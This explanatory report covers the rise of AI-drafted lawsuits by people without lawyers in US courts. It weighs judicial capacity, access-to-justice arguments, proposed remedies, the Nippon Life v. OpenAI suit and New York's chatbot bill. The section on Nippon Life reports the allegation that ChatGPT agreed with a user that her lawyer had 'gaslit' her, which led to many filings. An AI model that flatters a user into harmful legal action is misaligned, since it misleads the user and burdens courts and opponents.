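The Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, has not adopted a national rule on AI-written filings, as far as its public rulemaking shows. Its best-known AI proposal, draft Rule 707, would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert witnesses, but it would not affect a complaint that a plaintiff wrote with ChatGPT. The conference's rules committee published the draft for comment in August 2025. AI misuse was among the main topics when judiciary leaders met in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

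The judiciary can't hire more judges on its own, because only Congress can create judgeships. In December 2024, President Biden vetoed a bill that would have added 66. Shah and Levy write that there is "no easy margin along which to 'buy' extra judge capacity," in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. Courts can give more of the early work to magistrate judges and staff lawyers, but Congress also controls the money to hire them.

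At the conference Saxena covered, Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that sells AI to courts, gave a misleading statistic about the shortage. He said federal filings had grown 346% since 2004 without a matching increase in judges. The number of lawsuits has grown far less. Non-prisoner civil cases in fiscal 2025 were only 14% above their average before ChatGPT. Klapper may have been counting documents instead of cases.

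### Whether any of this reduces the load

No published study seems to have tested whether any of these measures reduces the number of filings or the time judges spend on them. Courts have so far ended about the same share of pro se cases within six months as before, despite the increase, but nobody knows whether better screening, clearer papers or longer hours explain this.

The threat of sanctions probably has little effect on the number of lawsuits filed without a lawyer. Vaquill counted 885 US cases involving people without lawyers in Charlotin's database, across all courts and years. That equals about 2% of the pro se lawsuits that federal courts received in fiscal 2025 alone. Sanctions could still make people check their citations, which would save opponents and judges time even if the number of lawsuits kept rising.

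A good way to test the standing orders is to compare judges who have them with judges who don't. Federal courts generally assign new cases at random among the judges in a district or courthouse, so the plaintiffs before a judge who bans AI or requires disclosure should be similar, on average, to those before a judge who does neither. Researchers could compare how many papers the two groups file, how many fake citations they use and how long their cases take. This comparison wouldn't show whether the rules discourage people from suing, because plaintiffs file before they know who their judge will be. To test that, researchers would need to compare whole districts before and after they adopt a rule.

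## Whether easier filing closes the justice gap or overloads the courts

When AI makes it easier to sue, the person who files benefits, while judges and defendants get more work. Whether the benefit justifies the extra work depends partly on facts nobody knows, such as how many of the additional claims are sound. It also depends on what courts are for, and people who have studied or complained about the rise in pro se lawsuits disagree about that.

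### The value of being heard

Getting into court can be valuable even to people who lose. Psychologists who study legal procedures, including Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, have found that people care about having their say as well as the result. Cohen-Sasson draws on that work to argue that someone whose claim a judge dismisses is in a different position from someone who could never reach a court.

More lawsuits can also produce more wins without improving any plaintiff's chances. If one plaintiff in 50 wins, 20,000 lawsuits produce 400 wins and 40,000 produce 800. OpenAI has told a federal court that ChatGPT "advances access to justice," as Kalish reports in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026).

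Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes a case that fits this view. Amr Abouelmagd and his ex-wife, both without lawyers, took a cross-border custody dispute from a federal court in Brooklyn to the Supreme Court. Abouelmagd got advice from friends and court clerks and used ChatGPT to help write his many motions. In December 2025, Justice Sonia Sotomayor denied an emergency motion in the case, a win for Abouelmagd. Justices routinely deny such motions, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of ChatGPT's work, but he was able to defend his position all the way to the Supreme Court.

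A plaintiff who files a complaint may still never be heard. The judge can dismiss the case based on the written filings, before the defendant has answered and without the plaintiff speaking to anyone at the court. Nearly half of the finished AI-flagged cases in the Miami study ended that early.

The arithmetic about wins also holds only if the additional plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued. Someone who would have hired a lawyer may be less likely to win alone. After a judge rejects a claim on the merits, the plaintiff generally can't bring it again, even if a lawyer later offers to take it.

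### Access to drafting and access to a remedy

Cohen-Sasson accepts that filing has value but, following the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur, distinguishes access to drafting from effective access. Access to drafting is the ability to produce a complaint that can be filed. Effective access, which is what most people want from a lawsuit, is the ability to get past the court's first review and obtain meaningful relief. In Cohen-Sasson's view, AI has expanded access to drafting without a matching gain in access to remedies.

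Judges dismissed AI-flagged complaints more often than others, and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often. This is the main evidence against easier filing closing the justice gap, but it only compares people who sued. Someone who would never have filed without a chatbot had no chance of a remedy from the court, so even a small chance is an improvement. A better test would compare how many people with a claim, including those who never sue, obtain something with and without AI. The number of pro se cases that settle within six months has more than doubled, so more people may be getting something.

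Cohen-Sasson has better evidence about who benefits. The share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver has fallen, although the number of filings with a waiver rose, so the poorest are still part of the increase. People on middle incomes may gain more from chatbots than the poorest, who are often the focus of research on access to justice, because even a free chatbot takes time and reading skill to use well.

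### A fixed number of judges

Shah and Levy begin their paper with *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that temporarily stopped taking submissions in February 2023. It had received five times the usual number, a surge it attributed to AI. Unlike a magazine, which can hire more editors or stop taking submissions, federal courts can't simply refuse cases, and only Congress can give them more judges.

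"Judges still only have 24 hours in a day," Shah told The New York Times, according to Financial Radars' *Thanks to AI, Folks Don't Think They Need Lawyers Anymore*. Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz's objection to Donald Sauve's 50 additional papers rests on the same limit, since time spent on them is taken from other people's cases.

In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal described irrelevant AI filings as an access-to-justice problem in themselves, warning that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to them (Mach, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*, 2026). When one person takes up a court's time with pointless filings, other people wait longer for a hearing.

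The federal data don't yet show such a delay. About the same share of cases ends within six months as before, with or without lawyers. That is less reassuring than it looks, because the wait in a queue doesn't grow in proportion to the work. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time to finish a job, including the wait, is

s / (1 − u)

where s is the time the work itself takes and u is the share of the time that the person doing it is busy. If that person is busy 80% of the time, the average is five times s. At 90% it is ten times s, and at 95% it is 20 times. A court with some slack could therefore absorb a large increase with little delay and then slow down sharply after a small one.

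No one seems to have published an estimate of how close the federal courts are to that point. Real judges also handle hundreds of cases at once, and they can respond to a heavier load by spending less time on each. Their decisions would then be less careful, which figures on speed don't measure. Cohen-Sasson may be right that filings are rising faster than courts can absorb them, but neither study shows it.

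### Tashea's objection to "burden"

Shah and Levy describe the additional cases as a burden on the courts. In Georgetown Law's critique, Jason Tashea objects that this blames people for using "the one resource they can afford." He argues that people on low incomes already couldn't afford lawyers, and increasingly people on middle incomes couldn't either, so many people who now use a chatbot had no other choice. Tashea has also been skeptical of legal technology, arguing in an earlier debate that there was little evidence it helped people.

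Tashea would rather focus on companies that sue in bulk. A few of them bring most of what he calls predatory debt cases, which they aim to win by default when the defendant doesn't respond. He cites evidence from state courts that corporate filers use AI too, and warns that cheaper bulk filing would help them take more money from poor people.

State court figures are compatible with that concern. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that many of these cases involve debt collectors or people without lawyers, and either group could be using AI. The increase of 1.2 million is about 65 times the rise in federal pro se cases since ChatGPT's release. But state filings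 were also recovering from the pandemic, and the Stanford study's main figure excludes debt collection cases, so it doesn't measure how often collectors use AI.

Debt cases show why "burden" can be a misleading word. A default judgment takes a court very little time because no one contests the case, so counting docket entries would make bulk filers look easy to deal with. A confused plaintiff who files 50 papers takes up far more of the court's time but may do much less harm.

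Still, bulk debt suits are mostly a problem in state courts, and they don't reduce the extra work in federal ones. Shah and Levy can measure that work without blaming anyone for it. "No other choice" is also too strong for some of the new plaintiffs. Most of the growth came from people without a fee waiver. Some of them may have been able to hire a lawyer, though others, like the Zhongs, couldn't find one who would take their case.

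### Whether effort was a good filter

The people who hold these positions all appeal to access, but they mean different things by it. Those who value being heard count a filed complaint as a gain in itself. Cohen-Sasson looks at whether filers get relief, Griffin is concerned with how courts divide their time, and Tashea asks why people couldn't get a lawyer in the first place.

They also differ on whether the effort of writing a complaint used to keep out the right people. A simplified version of Shah and Levy's model helps here. Suppose a plaintiff has a chance q of winning an amount B, and suing takes effort worth c. Suing is worthwhile if

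q × B ≥ c

so the lowest chance at which the person would sue is c / B. The figures below are invented.

| Amount at stake | Lowest chance worth suing for, if effort costs $3,000 | Lowest chance, if effort costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 75% | 25% |
| $20,000 | 15% | 5% |
| $100,000 | 3% | 1% |

At the higher cost, a worker with a 60% chance of recovering $4,000 in unpaid wages doesn't sue, while someone with a 5% chance of winning $100,000 does. At the lower cost, the worker sues too, but so does someone with a 10% chance of winning $20,000.

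The effort of filing therefore kept out many weak claims, but also good claims that were small. It was also unfair, since the same complaint might take $10,000 worth of effort for someone with two jobs and little English. The fairly stable mix of outcomes suggests that weak cases haven't swamped the rest, at least among cases that end quickly.

The plaintiff's calculation also leaves out what the lawsuit costs everyone else. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, and taxpayers pay for most of the court's work. If the effort of suing costs the plaintiff $1,000 instead of $3,000, while the employer still spends $30,000 on its defense, the plaintiff bears a smaller share of the total. Tashea would look first to the companies whose conduct leads people to sue and to the agencies that have stopped policing them. Employers' lawyers stress the bills their clients pay to fight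 bad claims. Each side has a point about some cases, but nobody can tell which ones without examining them.

### Legal aid, clinics and forms

The most direct answer to Tashea's complaint is more help from people. Jefferson Coulter, of the University of South Carolina's law school, proposes that courts treat free self-help clinics as basic infrastructure instead of charity. He argues that procedures designed for lawyers cause errors, postponed hearings and repeated trips to the clerk's office, and that permanent clinics could prevent some of these problems when nobody can fully represent a litigant. Legal Theory Blog's *Coulter on Courts Built for the Unrepresented* (2026) reproduces his abstract.

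A clinic volunteer can ask for missing facts, which the lawyers who reviewed chatbot conversations said the chatbots failed to do. The volunteer can also say that a claim is hopeless. The main objection is that help with paperwork may achieve much less than a lawyer at the hearing, as the Massachusetts eviction trials suggest. Clinics also need volunteers, and Coulter focuses mostly on family, housing, debt and probate cases, which state courts handle. In October 2026 this was still an academic proposal, although many federal districts already run self-help centers of some kind.

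People who aren't lawyers could provide more of this help, but laws against the unauthorized practice of law limit it. People may represent themselves, but a friend without a law license who drafts their complaint can break these laws. Arizona and Utah license some non-lawyers to give limited legal help in state matters. The usual objection to non-lawyers giving legal help is that clients can't judge the quality of the advice, which also applies to chatbots.

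Better complaint forms would be cheaper. The federal courts' existing forms don't cover consumer credit, fraud or unwanted telephone calls, though Shah and Levy consider complaints in those areas easy to turn into templates. They note the gap but don't propose filling it. A good form has separate fields for dates, names and events, which would help with complaints that read well but lack facts. It can't fix a claim with no legal basis, and a plaintiff can still have a chatbot fill it with confident prose. But this is one of the easiest proposals to try, because the Administrative Office can publish a new form without waiting for Congress.

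### More judges and magistrate judges

If the problem is a shortage of judges, the obvious remedy is to add more. Shah and Levy note that Congress last expanded the district courts comprehensively in 1990. The bill that President Biden vetoed in December 2024 would have added 66 judgeships over about a decade, an increase of about a tenth. Even that would not have kept up with the number of non-prisoner civil cases, which is already 14% above its earlier average, though cases differ greatly in how much work they need. The main obstacle is political, because whoever is president when a seat opens fills it. Shah and Levy expected no influx of judges when they wrote in March 2026.

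They suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, who already do much of the early work. This needs no new kind of court. However, a magistrate judge can decide a whole civil case only if all the parties agree. Otherwise a district judge has to make or review the major rulings, which may duplicate some of the work. Magistrate judges are busy too, and sending them more cases doesn't reduce the total amount of work.

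Choosing the cases would also be difficult, because a court would need to sort them by how hard they are. Shah and Levy's "simple" group doesn't measure difficulty, since it includes racketeering and antitrust suits. Current law already lets courts refer more work to magistrate judges, and Shah and Levy want them to do so more aggressively.

### AI tools for courts and a new lower court

Shah and Levy also propose relaxing the limits on judges' use of AI, so that courts gain some of the speed litigants already have. They overstate those limits, since national guidance already allows judges to experiment. Cohen-Sasson, however, argues that it isn't obvious courts should want to use AI. Litigants can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a court has to consider procurement rules, ethics and reliability. Cohen-Sasson also opposes banning AI for people without lawyers, because a ban would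 be hard to enforce and could stop some people from getting a remedy, and instead suggests training staff, setting up procedures for sorting cases and testing any AI tool carefully.

State courts have gone further. Robinson told Law360 that at least one court uses AI to check whether filings are sufficient. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who runs the American Arbitration Association, wants courts to offer online dispute resolution with AI. In 2025, the association and the National Center for State Courts announced that they were offering an AI tool nationwide to divert cases from court. McCormack has an interest in this, since her organization handles disputes outside court, but she also describes the main difficulty, which is that one county's court may have money for such a system while the next county's has no technology budget.

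Robinson recommends using AI for repetitive, error-prone tasks and notes that courts are cautious because people's rights are at stake. Checking that a complaint is signed and names the defendant carries little risk, but judging whether its facts are plausible is much riskier, and chatbots could learn to write complaints that pass the check without making better claims.

Shah and Levy's most drastic idea, which gets one sentence in their conclusion, is that the country may need a new lower court that "triages the simplest cases mostly with AI" if the existing ones are too busy. Triage means sorting, so they aren't quite proposing that AI decide cases. But they don't explain what happens after the sorting, who could appeal it, or whether a person would check it. The sorting would in effect decide a case if a wrong label kept a good claim from going any further.

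Such a court would also undercut the value of being heard, because another AI system might read a plaintiff's AI-drafted complaint before any person did. The court is so far only an idea in a working paper. Congress would have to create it, and giving it power over outcomes would surely bring a constitutional challenge. Court staff could first test a sorting tool on closed cases, comparing its labels with the judges' decisions.

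### Suing the maker of the chatbot

The insurer Nippon Life wants OpenAI to pay for litigation that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later, her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen the claim. The insurer alleges that she gave ChatGPT their correspondence, asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and fired her lawyers after ChatGPT agreed.

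ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* says the complaint lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements that she then filed with ChatGPT's help. After the court refused to reopen the settlement, she started a new lawsuit. Nippon is asking for $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practicing law without a license. The last claim relies on an Illinois law from the mid-1800s about unlicensed individuals. Kalish points out that a 1917 Illinois law banning corporations from providing legal services seems a more natural fit, but Nippon didn't use it.

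OpenAI asked the judge in May to end Nippon Life's lawsuit, arguing that the people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). OpenAI also argues that a system that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon replies that it is suing the company, which trained ChatGPT and allegedly knew about the chats through its monitoring. Nippon also cites OpenAI's account of another incident, in which OpenAI described AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

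Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal help and then calling it a word predictor. That isn't quite fair, because a book of legal forms can help people get to court without intending anything. Nippon's argument about what OpenAI itself knew is stronger, but Nippon would have to prove that OpenAI knew about this settlement and meant to disrupt it. The incident with the agents is weak evidence of what happened in one woman's conversation.

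*Designed to Cross* treats the case as a question of product design. It argues that developers should build legal software that can't cross from giving legal information to practicing law, regardless of how accurate its answers are or what disclaimers it carries. That line is hard to draw. Stating the filing deadline gives information, but telling a particular person that her deadline is next Friday applies the law to her case, which is the help she needs.

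The licensing law also fits this plaintiff poorly. In an 1841 case that Kalish describes, the Illinois Supreme Court said the law protected people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders." Here the plaintiff is the opponent of the woman who received the bad advice. If opponents could recover their costs from AI companies, the companies would have a reason to refuse legal questions from everyone, including people with good claims. The lawsuit was still pending on October 9, 2026.

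### New York's chatbot bill

A New York bill, S7263, would let people sue over a chatbot's professional advice. Its sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, told Reuters that no law stops a language model from saying it is a lawyer and then giving legal advice, according to Law Commentary's *New York Senate Bill Would Bar AI Chatbots*.

The bill covers much more than false claims to be a lawyer. It forbids a chatbot's "proprietor" to let it give any substantive response, information or advice that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. A proprietor couldn't escape liability by telling users they are talking to a machine, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, writes that "proprietor" covers whoever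 owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the technology to someone else. OpenAI would therefore be liable for ChatGPT, but probably not for another company's chatbot that runs on its model.

Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill is vague and would leave courts to guess which information a chatbot may lawfully give. For example, it is unclear whether a chatbot could still tell the warehouse worker that she has 90 days to sue, so a cautious company would probably block the question.

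The New York State Bar Association Committee on AI and Emerging Technologies supports the bill but considers it too broad, because it also covers land surveying and interior design (*Memorandum in Support*, 2026). The committee wants lawmakers to take one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at risk. Lawyers have a financial interest in limiting a competitor, but the concern about harm is real, since reviewers found bad advice in the chatbot audit.

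A narrower law could address the problem Gonzalez described by forbidding chatbots to claim a professional license, while still allowing them to give accurate legal information. The state Senate amended the bill on May 26, 2026 and sent it back to its Rules Committee on June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). An identical bill had reached its final reading stage in the Assembly on June 1. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the two-year session ends at the close of 2026, its sponsors will have to start again in 2027.
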